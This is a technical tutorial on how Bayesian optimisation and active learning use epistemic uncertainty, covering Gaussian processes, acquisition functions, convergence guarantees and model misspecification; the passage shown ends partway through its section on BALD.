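# Epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian optimisation and active learning: how acquisition functions use it and where variance-based ones fail

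## Choosing the next query with a model and its uncertainty

Bayesian optimisation and active learning are methods for deciding which experiment to run or which example to label next when trying every candidate would take too much time or money. Both fit a statistical model to the results so far, then use it to predict each candidate's outcome and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. People use these methods because data are scarce, which is when the uncertainty estimate matters most. If that estimate is badly wrong, the methods spend the budget on the wrong queries.

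The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) says a typical materials science problem has 5 to 15 design variables, such as composition, temperature and annealing time, and that a single round of experiments can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. Ten variables with only three settings each give 59,049 combinations.

*Bayesian Optimization Across the Spectrum of Knowledge* (Hvarfner, 2025) describes the standard loop. The optimiser starts with a handful of results and fits a surrogate model to them, which predicts the outcomes of queries not yet made. An acquisition function then scores every candidate using the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty. The optimiser queries the candidate with the highest score, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate, repeating the process until the budget runs out.

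As an example of optimisation, *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a contest in which a Bayesian optimiser and 50 expert chemists tried to raise the yield of one reaction by choosing conditions from a ten-dimensional space. The chemists' yield was 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser's average had passed theirs, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

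In active learning, the query is usually a request for a label. Suppose someone wants to train an image classifier and has a million unlabelled photographs, but can afford to have annotators label only a few thousand. The classifier itself is the surrogate. The acquisition function ranks the unlabelled photographs, the annotators label those at the top, and the classifier is retrained.

Bayesian optimisation and active learning use the same loop for different goals. The chemist wants one good set of conditions and has little use for an accurate account of the bad ones, whereas the classifier has to be right about whatever pictures it is given. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) describes a network of temperature sensors in a building, where either goal would make sense and every reading drains a battery. If the goal is to map the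 temperature everywhere, it is sensible to choose the sensor whose reading the model is most uncertain about. That rule is wasteful for finding the hottest spot, because it takes readings in places that are almost certainly cold. Scores for optimisation, such as expected improvement and upper confidence bounds, therefore combine the uncertainty with the predicted value.

### The Gaussian process

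The usual surrogate in Bayesian optimisation is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the unknown function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, so conditioning on data gives a closed-form mean and variance at every other input.

Most of the modelling consists of choosing the kernel, $k(x,x')$, which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$ for a single input variable. Its lengthscale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which one value remains informative about another, so it is short for a wiggly function and long for a smooth one. The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function tends to stray from its average. A separate parameter, the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, describes how much repeated measurements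 at the same input would scatter.

Write $X$ for the inputs queried so far, $\mathbf{y}$ for the outcomes, $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of those inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ for the vector of kernel values between them and a new input $x_*$. If the average before any data is zero, the posterior mean and variance of the function at $x_*$ are

$$\mu(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

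The mean is a weighted sum of the outcomes seen so far. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how close the data are to the candidate point.

A single observation is enough to see this at work. Let the signal variance and the lengthscale both be 1 and the noise variance 0.1, and suppose that a measurement at $x=0$ gives $y=1$. At the nearby input $x=0.5$ the kernel value is 0.88, so the posterior mean is 0.88/1.1 = 0.80 and the variance is 1 − 0.88²/1.1 = 0.29. At $x=3$ the kernel value is only 0.01. The mean there is 0.01 and the variance 1.00, which is to say that the measurement has taught the model almost nothing about that input. (These are variances of the underlying function. To predict a fresh measurement one adds the noise variance, which at $x=0.5$ makes 0.39.)

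The formula for the variance does not include the outcomes $\mathbf{y}$. If the measurement had been 10, the mean at $x=0.5$ would be 8.0 and the variance would still be 0.29, even though a result more than nine standard deviations from the model's prediction strongly suggests that something is wrong with the model. The variance does depend heavily on the model's assumptions. With a lengthscale of 3 instead of 1, the variance at $x=3$ drops from 1.00 to 0.67 on the same data.

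In practice the outcomes do affect the model's variance indirectly, because people rarely fix the lengthscale and the noise variance in advance. Hvarfner explains that the common method is to pick the values that make the observed data most probable, sometimes with a prior to rule out implausible ones. This can go wrong with few observations, because a wiggly function measured precisely and a smooth function measured with a lot of noise may fit the same points about equally well but imply quite different variances between them.

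### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Gaussian processes need a lot of computation when the dataset is large, and most people prefer neural networks for images or text. An ordinary network gives one prediction for each input and no posterior variance, so the variance needs a substitute. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual ones, both of which approximate a Bayesian posterior from how much predictions differ.

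A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, trained on the same task, that differ because of randomness in their starting weights and training. The variance of their predictions is the measure of uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict yields of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74% for one set of conditions and 40, 58, 62, 85 and 90% for another. The standard deviation is about 1.4 points for the first set and 18 for the second, so the second counts as far more uncertain, although its average prediction is only five points lower.

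Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty from a single network, which avoids training several. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. If dropout stays on at prediction time, running the same input through the network many times gives different predictions, and their variance serves as the uncertainty.

### Chance, ignorance and wrong assumptions

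A prediction can be wrong because the outcome is partly random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the learner lacks information (epistemic uncertainty). More data of the same kind can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives an example in which noise and epistemic uncertainty separate cleanly. Outcomes scatter around a straight line, and the noise variance grows from 1.54 at $x=-2$ to 4.10 at $x=2$. The learner is given the noise variance at each input but has to estimate the line from ten examples, whose inputs cluster around zero. Under squared loss, its total uncertainty at any input is the noise variance plus the posterior variance of the line's height. More examples drive the posterior variance towards zero but leave the noise variance unchanged, so a learner that kept querying at $x=2$ because its prediction errors there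 stayed large would be wasting queries.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the learner can observe. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part. For example, if a reaction's yield varies with room humidity, that variation is noise until someone records the humidity, and then a model can learn it.

Different measures of "lack of knowledge" can disagree. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed the possible models to two, which make completely certain but contradictory predictions. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement among plausible models, but almost zero if it means how many models remain plausible. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find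 definitions based on density, information and variance, and argue that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want them to cover. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, conclude that researchers should state which decision an estimate is meant to support. That seems right, and it matters here because choosing a query is a different decision from, say, declining to make a prediction.

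The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty for choosing queries is a variance, which reflects only the possibilities that the model allows. A model is misspecified when its assumptions exclude the true function or the true noise. If the model is a straight line and the true function is a curve, more data will pin down the best line and the posterior variance will go to zero, but the gap between line and curve will remain. This gap is a form of bias, the systematic part of a model's error, which would remain after averaging the predictions over many training sets and random seeds. Flexible models can also have this bias. Lahlou and colleagues point out that limited computing time, regularisation and early stopping can keep a neural network from reaching functions that its architecture could represent.

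### Calibration and sharpness

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. The model is overconfident if those intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time, and underconfident if they contain it 99% of the time.

A forecaster can pass this test while knowing very little. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasting occasions. For each, they drew a number from a standard normal distribution to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that number with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows the state and forecasts that second distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which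 is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The climatological forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.7% of the time, against 90.0% for the ideal forecaster's, but they were 4.65 units wide against 3.29.

A climatological forecast lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. In a search, a climatological surrogate would give every candidate the same prediction and uncertainty, so all candidates would get the same score and the loop would in effect pick at random.

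Another forecaster in the same simulation is perhaps more worrying. For each task, it picks at random from three wrong forecasts: one centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low, and one centred correctly but with too large a variance. Its 90% intervals still contained the outcome 89.5% of the time, because the errors nearly cancel. An acquisition function compares individual candidates, and good average coverage does not guarantee that the uncertainty is right at any of them.

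### Two meanings of "regret"

Papers on these subjects use "regret" for two different things. In work on optimisation, it measures how far the queries fall short of the best possible one. If a reaction's highest possible yield is 99% and three experiments have true yields of 60, 80 and 95%, their instantaneous regrets, as Srinivas and colleagues define them, are 39, 19 and 4 points, and the cumulative regret is 62. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) also treats simple regret, the shortfall of the single point reported at the end of the search, which is 4 if the chemist reports the third experiment. "Optimisation regret" is a clearer name for these measures.

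Franc and Paplham, and later Paplhám and colleagues, use "regret" to mean a predictor's expected loss at an input minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor there. Lahlou and colleagues call the same quantity excess risk, which is less ambiguous. In the straight-line example, the true average at $x=2$ is 2 and the noise variance is 4.10. Predicting 3 there gives an expected squared loss of 5.10, of which 4.10 is unavoidable and 1 is excess risk.

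Optimisation regret and excess risk can each be large while the other is zero. A search can find the true optimum, and so end with no optimisation regret, even if its surrogate has very high excess risk across most of the space, provided that the surrogate's errors never make a poor candidate look like the best one. A chemist whose surrogate has no excess risk anywhere can still have large optimisation regret if they keep running experiments that it correctly predicts will fail.

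## Acquisition functions for finding an optimum, and what their guarantees assume

Acquisition functions for optimisation differ in how they combine a candidate's predicted value with its standard deviation, and therefore in how much harm a wrong standard deviation does. Several of them have been proven to find the optimum eventually, but only under strong assumptions that someone with thirty measurements can rarely check.

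Suppose we want to maximise $f$. The surrogate models the value $f(x)$ at a candidate $x$ as normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $f^+$ be the incumbent, the best value observed so far, and let $z = (\mu - f^+)/\sigma$ be the number of standard deviations by which the candidate's mean exceeds $f^+$. $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal.

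### Four rules

The probability of improvement (PI) is the chance that the candidate beats the incumbent:

$$\mathrm{PI} = \Phi(z).$$

A larger standard deviation raises this score if the candidate's mean lies below the incumbent and lowers it if the mean lies above. The score does not depend on the size of the improvement, so the rule favours small, nearly certain gains. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, point out an extreme case in which the optimiser measures improvement against the highest posterior mean instead of the best observation. The candidate with that mean then scores exactly one half and no other candidate can score more, so uncertainty has no effect on the choice. The usual remedy is to add a small margin, called jitter, to the value that a candidate must beat.

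Expected improvement (EI) also counts the size of the gain. The improvement is $f(x) - f^+$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. Write $f(x) = \mu + \sigma u$, where $u$ is standard normal. The improvement is positive when $u > -z$, so

$$\mathrm{EI} = \int_{-z}^{\infty} (\mu - f^+ + \sigma u)\,\varphi(u)\,du = (\mu - f^+)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z).$$

With the mean held fixed, the derivative of EI with respect to $\sigma$ is $\varphi(z)$, which is positive, so more uncertainty always raises EI. The effect is steep for candidates whose mean is below the incumbent. EI is $0.083\sigma$ when the mean is one standard deviation below the incumbent, $0.0085\sigma$ at two and $0.0004\sigma$ at three. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, describes EI as the best choice when the next measurement is the last. It does not account for how the information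 from a query could improve the choice of later ones.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

$$\mathrm{UCB} = \mu + \beta\sigma.$$

Each extra unit of standard deviation adds $\beta$ to the score, whatever the mean. If the surrogate's predictive distribution is normal, the score is a quantile of that distribution. With $\beta = 2$, the true value has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the score, according to the surrogate. *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021) extends the rule to surrogates with non-normal predictions by scoring each candidate with a fixed quantile of its predictive distribution.

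Thompson sampling draws one function at random from the posterior and queries the candidate where that function is highest, rather than ranking candidates by a fixed score. For a Gaussian process on a finite list of candidates, the draw is one set of values from a joint normal distribution with the posterior means and covariances. The probability of selecting a candidate equals the surrogate's probability that it is the best one. A candidate with a low mean and a large standard deviation sometimes gets a high draw, so the method explores without a multiplier.

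### Two candidates

Let the incumbent be 1.0. Candidate A has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, so it is probably about as good as the best result so far. Candidate B has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.4, so it is probably worse but might be much better. For B, $z = -0.75$ and

$$\mathrm{EI} = -0.3 \times 0.227 + 0.4 \times 0.301 = 0.052.$$

For A, $z = 0$ and EI is $0.1 \times 0.399 = 0.040$. B therefore has the higher EI, and it also has the higher UCB score with a multiplier of 2. The table gives each pair of scores, A's first, with these standard deviations, with B's halved, and with both halved. The Thompson sampling figures are calculated as if the beliefs about A and B were independent.

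| Standard deviations | PI | EI | UCB | Thompson sampling picks B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4 | 0.50, 0.23 | 0.040, 0.052 | 1.2, 1.5 | 23% | 0.01, 0.16 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.07 | 0.040, 0.006 | 1.2, 1.1 | 9% | 0.01, 0.04 |
| 0.05, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.07 | 0.020, 0.006 | 1.1, 1.1 | 7% | 0.0025, 0.04 |

Halving B's standard deviation cuts its EI about ninefold and its UCB from 1.5 to 1.1, and both rules switch to A. PI preferred A all along. (A jitter of 0.2 would have reversed that in the first row, where A's score would fall to 0.02 and B's only to 0.11.)

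The last row shows the effect of a surrogate being overconfident everywhere by the same factor. EI chooses A there too, although B is still four times as uncertain. Shrinking both standard deviations by about 17% is enough to change EI's choice. UCB ties exactly when both are halved and chooses A if they shrink further. These choices depend on the absolute size of the standard deviations because EI and UCB weigh them against differences in the mean.

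A rule that ranks candidates by variance alone, such as the one for mapping temperatures across a building, picks B in all three rows. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Only an error that affects some candidates more than others can change it, and in this example the error would have to bring B's standard deviation below A's.

### Expected improvement with fixed and estimated kernels

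*Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (Vazquez and Bect, 2007) proves the modest guarantee that EI's queries eventually come arbitrarily close to every point of the domain. If the function is continuous, the best value found therefore converges to the optimum. The theorem assumes that the Gaussian process prior stays fixed during the search and that its kernel meets mild conditions. It covers almost every function that the prior could generate and every function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

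The RKHS is a set of functions defined by the kernel, all as smooth as the posterior means the kernel produces. Each function has a norm, which is small if the function varies gently over the kernel's lengthscale and large if it bends sharply. Much of the theory treats the unknown function as fixed and assumes only that its norm is finite, or below some known number.

Bull adds convergence rates for optimisation without measurement noise. They bound the gap between the optimum and the best value found, and depend on the number of input variables $d$ and a smoothness parameter $\nu$ of the kernel. Matérn kernels, a popular family, have a finite $\nu$, and the squared exponential kernel is their limit as $\nu$ grows. If the kernel parameters are fixed in advance and the function is in the RKHS, EI's gap after $n$ queries is at most of order $n^{-\nu/d}$ for $\nu \le 1$, up to a logarithmic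 factor, and $n^{-1/d}$ for smoother kernels.

The best rate any method can guarantee over this class is $n^{-\nu/d}$. With five variables and $\nu = 2.5$, halving that guaranteed gap takes four times as many queries, but halving the gap Bull proves for EI takes 32 times as many. A grid fixed in advance also reaches the best rate, if one fits a smooth interpolant to the results and reports its optimum. No one would recommend a grid for expensive experiments, and Bull accepts that worst-case rates may be the wrong way to compare optimisers. Worst-case rates are more useful for showing when a method fails completely.

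EI can fail to converge to the optimum when the optimiser estimates the kernel's scale from the data, as most people do. Bull's second setting uses the maximum likelihood estimate of the signal variance and may also estimate the lengthscales within fixed bounds. For any kernel with finite $\nu$, there are functions of arbitrarily small norm on which the best value EI finds always stays at least some fixed distance from the optimum, with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

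The reason is the common shrinkage from the last row of the table. The maximum likelihood estimate of the signal variance is a sum of squares divided by $n$. For a function of norm $R$, that sum cannot exceed $R^2$ however many points the optimiser adds, so the estimated scale is at most $R/\sqrt{n}$. The standard deviation at every candidate is proportional to this scale, so it shrinks even in regions the optimiser has never sampled. The difference between the incumbent and the predicted mean in such a region need not shrink, in which case it grows relative to the standard deviation and EI collapses there.

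Bull's convergence bound for fixed parameters loosens quickly as the scale $\sigma$ shrinks, because it contains the factor $\tau(R/\sigma)/\tau(-R/\sigma)$, where $\tau(x) = x\Phi(x) + \varphi(x)$. This factor is 13 when the scale equals $R$, about 7,900 when it is a third of $R$, and about 94 million when it is a fifth. The estimated scale drops to a third of $R$ by the ninth query at the latest, and to a fifth by the twenty-fifth at the latest.

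The functions in Bull's counterexamples are reasonable to optimise, but they are flat over whole intervals, and a Gaussian process assigns probability zero to such functions. Bull fixes the problem by leaving out the division by $n$ in the estimate. The resulting estimate looks odd under the Gaussian process model, but the change restores the earlier rates for each function in the RKHS of the longest allowed lengthscales. The fix also needs a rule, such as querying at random, for when all observations so far are identical and EI is zero everywhere.

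A simpler fix is to choose a fixed fraction of the queries uniformly at random. This brings EI close to the best possible rate for every finite $\nu$, even with the maximum likelihood estimate. Random queries alone would not generally be enough, because the method also needs the surrogate to infer where the optimum is.

Pion and Vazquez (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Lower-Tail Calibration of Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization*, also keep maximum likelihood and prove that their version of EI queries densely when measurements have no noise. Unlike the algorithm in Bull's counterexample, theirs adjusts each predictive distribution before computing EI. It adjusts only the part beyond a threshold among the better observations, because EI depends only on what the surrogate predicts beyond the incumbent.

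### Why the upper confidence bound works

The argument for UCB with a Gaussian process (GP-UCB) starts from the assumption that, at some step, the band $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$ contains the true function at every candidate. Let $x^*$ be the best candidate and $x_t$ the one the optimiser queries at that step.

1. The band contains $f$ at the optimum, so $f(x^*) \le \mu(x^*) + \beta\sigma(x^*)$.
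2. The optimiser chose the highest upper bound, so $\mu(x^*) + \beta\sigma(x^*) \le \mu(x_t) + \beta\sigma(x_t)$.
3. The band contains $f$ at the queried point, so $f(x_t) \ge \mu(x_t) - \beta\sigma(x_t)$.

Subtracting the third line from the first two gives

$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le 2\beta\sigma(x_t).$$

The optimisation regret of one step is at most twice the multiplier times the standard deviation at the point queried. In the example, UCB queries B, so the optimisation regret is at most $2 \times 2 \times 0.4 = 1.6$. A query can therefore have large regret only where the surrogate's standard deviation is large, and a measurement there is very informative.

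The rest of the proof shows that this cannot continue for long. A measurement at $x_t$ gives $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + \sigma^2(x_t)/\sigma_n^2)$ units of information about the function, where $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the first measurement at an input gives 1.20 units and a second at the same input only 0.32. Srinivas and colleagues write $\gamma_T$ for the most information that any $T$ queries could collect. This limit also bounds the sum of the variances at the queried points, so the cumulative optimisation regret after $T$ queries is at most a constant times $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, where $\beta_T$ is the multiplier at step $T$.

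For the squared exponential kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$, so the average optimisation regret per query goes to zero as $T$ increases. This does not guarantee low regret when there are few experiments. With ten variables and 50 experiments, for example, $(\log T)^{d+1} = (\log 50)^{11}$, which is about three million.

Srinivas and colleagues' theorem for finite candidate sets has a demanding list of assumptions. The true function must be a random draw from the very Gaussian process that the optimiser uses, with its kernel known and its prior variance at most 1 everywhere. The noise must be Gaussian, independent and of known variance. To make the band hold everywhere and at every step with probability $1-\delta$, the multiplier must be

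$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\log\left(|D|\,t^2\pi^2/6\delta\right)},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of candidates. For the 59,049 combinations of ten variables with three settings each, and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 5.3 at the first experiment and 6.6 at the fiftieth. The multiplier of 2 in the example has no such guarantee behind it.

A second version of the theorem assumes a fixed function with an RKHS norm of at most $B$, instead of a random draw from a Gaussian process. The multiplier depends on $B$, so the algorithm needs a value for it. This assumption is not a weaker form of the first, because functions drawn from a Gaussian process are rougher than those in its RKHS and almost never belong to it.

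Li and Luo obtain similar finite-time bounds for EI with noisy measurements, while the optimiser relearns the lengthscales as it goes. This may seem to contradict Bull's non-convergence result, but there are two differences. Li and Luo keep the signal variance fixed, and they multiply the standard deviation inside EI by a factor that changes from round to round and plays much the same role as $\beta$. The learned lengthscales may depend only on past data, and the kernels that they produce must satisfy a technical condition that makes them comparable. For PI without jitter the worst-case guarantee is weaker. (The same analysis covers surrogates that give each observation less weight than usual.)

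### Where the argument breaks

Steps 1 and 3 hold only if the band contains the function. Step 2 holds either way, because it only restates how the optimiser chose.

Suppose A's true value is 1.0 and B's is 1.45. The original band at B, from −0.1 to 1.5, contains the true value. With B's standard deviation halved, the band runs from 0.3 to 1.1 and excludes it, so step 1 fails. The optimiser queries A, and the formula would give an upper bound of $2 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ on its optimisation regret, but the actual regret is 0.45. Further measurements of A reduce its standard deviation, so the calculated bound shrinks towards zero while the actual regret stays at 0.45.

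The search recovers in this case because the optimiser queries B once A's standard deviation falls below 0.05, which brings A's upper bound below 1.1. But if B's stated standard deviation were 0.1, its upper bound would be 0.9, below A's mean. The optimiser would then never query B, as long as the multiplier stayed at 2 and measurements of A gave no information about B.

A failure at step 3 is usually less serious, because the surrogate was too optimistic about a candidate that the optimiser has just measured. Being too pessimistic about the optimum is more dangerous, because the optimiser may then never take the measurement that would correct the error.

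Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, find the same weak point when they try to repeat the proof for a model that is wrong by a small, unknown amount. Most of the terms involve standard deviations at queried points, which the information argument bounds as before. But one term is a sum of standard deviations at the optimum $x^*$, which need not shrink because the optimiser need not query there.

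### A model that is nearly right

Bogunovic and Krause define "slightly wrong" to mean that the true function differs by at most $\varepsilon$, at every input, from some function whose RKHS norm is at most $B$. They assume that the optimiser is given the kernel and $B$, and that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

If $\varepsilon$ is also known, the band can be widened to cover the error. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each of $t$ outcomes can shift it at $x$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}\,\sigma(x)$, where $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the surrogate uses. Adding $\varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}$ to the multiplier on $\sigma(x)$ is therefore enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the addition is 1.1 by the 50th query and 2.2 by the 200th. The multiplier has to grow because the surrogate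 narrows its band as if each new measurement were independent evidence, but a systematic error does not average out.

With the wider band, the cumulative optimisation regret is of the same order as for a correct model, plus a term of order $\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, so the average regret per query no longer goes to zero. Bogunovic and Krause show that no algorithm can avoid a term proportional to $\varepsilon T$. Their example is a function that equals $\varepsilon$ at a single point and zero everywhere else. Every measurement will almost certainly return zero, and every query then falls short by $\varepsilon$. The example shows that the bound cannot improve much, but a spike that no method could find has little to do with the practical problem of a badly chosen kernel.

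People seldom know $\varepsilon$. Bogunovic and Krause's algorithm for that case, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, gives up on optimism and chooses queries by variance alone. It works in episodes, each twice as long as the last:

- At the start of an episode the algorithm forgets all its data and returns to the prior. It then repeatedly queries the remaining candidate with the largest posterior variance.
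- At the end it computes the usual band, without any widening, and discards every candidate whose upper bound lies below the highest lower bound.

The algorithm always queries where the variance is largest, so the standard deviation at every remaining candidate ends up no greater than the average over the points queried. This includes the best remaining candidate, which bounds the term that made the UCB proof fail. The confidence bands may be wrong, so the algorithm can still discard the optimum, but after each episode at least one remaining candidate has a value close to the best at the start of that episode. The resulting bound matches the one for known $\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors, and for $\varepsilon = 0$ it is the standard bound for a correct model.

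Choosing queries by posterior variance is the cruder rule, but it has the better guarantee. It wastes measurements when the surrogate is right, but because the posterior variance does not depend on the observed outcomes, misleading outcomes cannot affect which points are queried within an episode.

Elimination no longer works if the set of candidates changes from round to round. For this case, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of the widened UCB rule, each with a different guess for $\varepsilon$, and drop any copy whose results are worse than its bound allows.

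These results cover a wide range of errors, because functions in the RKHS of a common kernel such as the squared exponential can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely if their norm is allowed to be large enough. A function that varies much faster than the kernel's lengthscale suggests requires a large $B$. If the optimiser uses too small a $B$, $\varepsilon$ is large and the guarantee becomes very weak.

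### A wrong prior

A wrong lengthscale is probably the most common large error. In *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) drew a function from a Gaussian process with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1.5, then fitted it using lengthscale 3, signal variance 1 and the correct noise variance of 0.1. The inputs were uniformly random between −10 and 10. The 95% band was already narrow and inaccurate after three observations, and it was still wrong after 60.

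A bad prior can still matter after a lot of data when the model has infinitely many dimensions, as a Gaussian process does. Neiswanger and Ramdas stress that Bayesian intervals and ordinary confidence intervals need not agree in large samples for such models. The common intuition that enough data will correct a bad prior comes from models with a few parameters, where the two do agree. Their experiment also kept the lengthscale fixed. They expect that re-estimating it during the search would ease some of these problems, though probably only if the kernel is a good match and the function is about equally smooth everywhere.

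Their alternative is a band that remains valid under any prior. The band is built from the ratio of each possible function's prior density to its posterior density. For the true function, this ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next measurement equals its current value. A non-negative quantity with these properties has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The set of functions whose ratio is below 20 therefore contains the true function at all times with probability at least 95%.

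The theorem holds for any acquisition function and any stopping rule, but it assumes Gaussian noise with known variance. When Neiswanger and Ramdas doubled the true noise, the band began to fail. The computed version also departs slightly from the theorem, because it mildly restricts how wiggly the functions in the set can be. Without some such restriction, measurements would give no information about the function at inputs between them.

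Such a band restores steps 1 and 3 of the UCB argument, so the optimisation regret of a single query is again at most the width of the band at the queried point. The other half of the proof needs the band to narrow at a known rate as data accumulate, which this construction does not establish. Neiswanger and Ramdas give no bound on optimisation regret. If the prior is right, their band is wider than the ordinary one and the search takes longer to find the optimum. In their simulations with a wrong prior, the ordinary rule failed to find the optimum.

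Yu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation*, ask how much GP-UCB loses if one leaves the wrong belief as it is. They study optimisers in which a language model writes the surrogate from documents about the task, but their theorem applies wherever the belief comes from. Let $\kappa_t$ be the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the belief that a correct Bayesian would hold at step $t$ to the belief that the surrogate states. Let $\bar\kappa_T$ be its average over $T$ steps, and $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest possible optimisation regret of a single query. If the optimiser always finds the exact maximum of the acquisition function, then

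$$\frac{\mathbb{E}R_T}{T} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{C\,\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T}{T}} + \Delta_{\max}\left(\frac{\delta}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{\bar\kappa_T}{2}}\right),$$

where $R_T$ is the cumulative optimisation regret, $C$ depends on the prior variance and the noise, and $\delta$ limits the total probability that the surrogate itself gives to its bands failing.

The proof changes one step of the earlier argument, the probability that the surrogate's band fails. The true probability can exceed the small probability the surrogate assigns by at most the total variation distance between the true and stated beliefs, which is at most $\sqrt{\kappa_t/2}$. Whenever the band fails, the proof assumes the worst possible query. The theorem requires a finite set of candidates, bounded prior variance and noise, and a surrogate that changes only by conditioning on new data. If someone changes the prior during the search,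 the argument has to start again.

The first term goes to zero as before, but the last one does so only if the error in the belief goes away. Suppose a single candidate has the right mean but a stated standard deviation half what it should be, like B in the second row of the table. The divergence is then 0.81, and the penalty is 64% of $\Delta_{\max}$ for as long as the error persists. Part of that penalty is slack in the proof, since the exact total variation distance is 0.32. But the divergence covers the joint belief about all the candidates, so with three independent candidates that have the same error, the penalty exceeds $\Delta_{\max}$ and the bound is vacuous. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a Gaussian process that is overconfident by a factor of two across a whole search space.

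If an optimiser's belief is wrong for only a fixed number of early steps, the effect on its average loss shrinks toward zero over a long search. Yu and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed, because the optimiser uses its current belief to choose each new measurement. A wrong and overconfident prior can keep it away from the regions where measurements would correct the error.

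## Acquisition functions for learning an accurate model

When the goal is an accurate model, a label is useful if it improves the model's predictions, whether or not it beats the best value found so far. Calculating that improvement directly takes a lot of computation, so most acquisition functions score something easier to compute. Local rules use only the model's predictions for the candidate, while global rules estimate how labelling it would change predictions at all the inputs where accuracy matters. The two kinds can choose different queries even when the model's uncertainty is exactly right.

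### Local rules

Uncertainty sampling requests labels where the current prediction is least certain. If a classifier gives class $c$ the probability $p(c\mid x)$, one measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x),$$

which is highest when all classes are equally probable. Another is the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest classes, where a small gap means an uncertain prediction. With two classes, entropy and margin rank candidates identically. With three they can disagree: probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the smallest possible margin, but 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have the higher entropy (1.09 against 0.69, using natural logarithms).

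Neither measure separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so uncertainty sampling can waste its budget on photographs too blurred for anyone to tell whether they show a cat or a dog.

Query by committee uses disagreement between models instead. Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, describe the original version, which samples several classifiers from all those consistent with the labels so far and requests a label when their predictions differ. Any answer then rules out some of the remaining classifiers. For numerical outcomes, the usual score is the variance of the $M$ members' predictions $\hat y_m$ around their mean $\bar y$, as in a deep ensemble:

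$$\mathrm{QBC}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\hat y_m(x) - \bar y(x)\right)^2.$$

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced under that name, treats a label's value as the information it gives about the model's parameters $\theta$. The score is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over $\theta$, and it has two equivalent forms:

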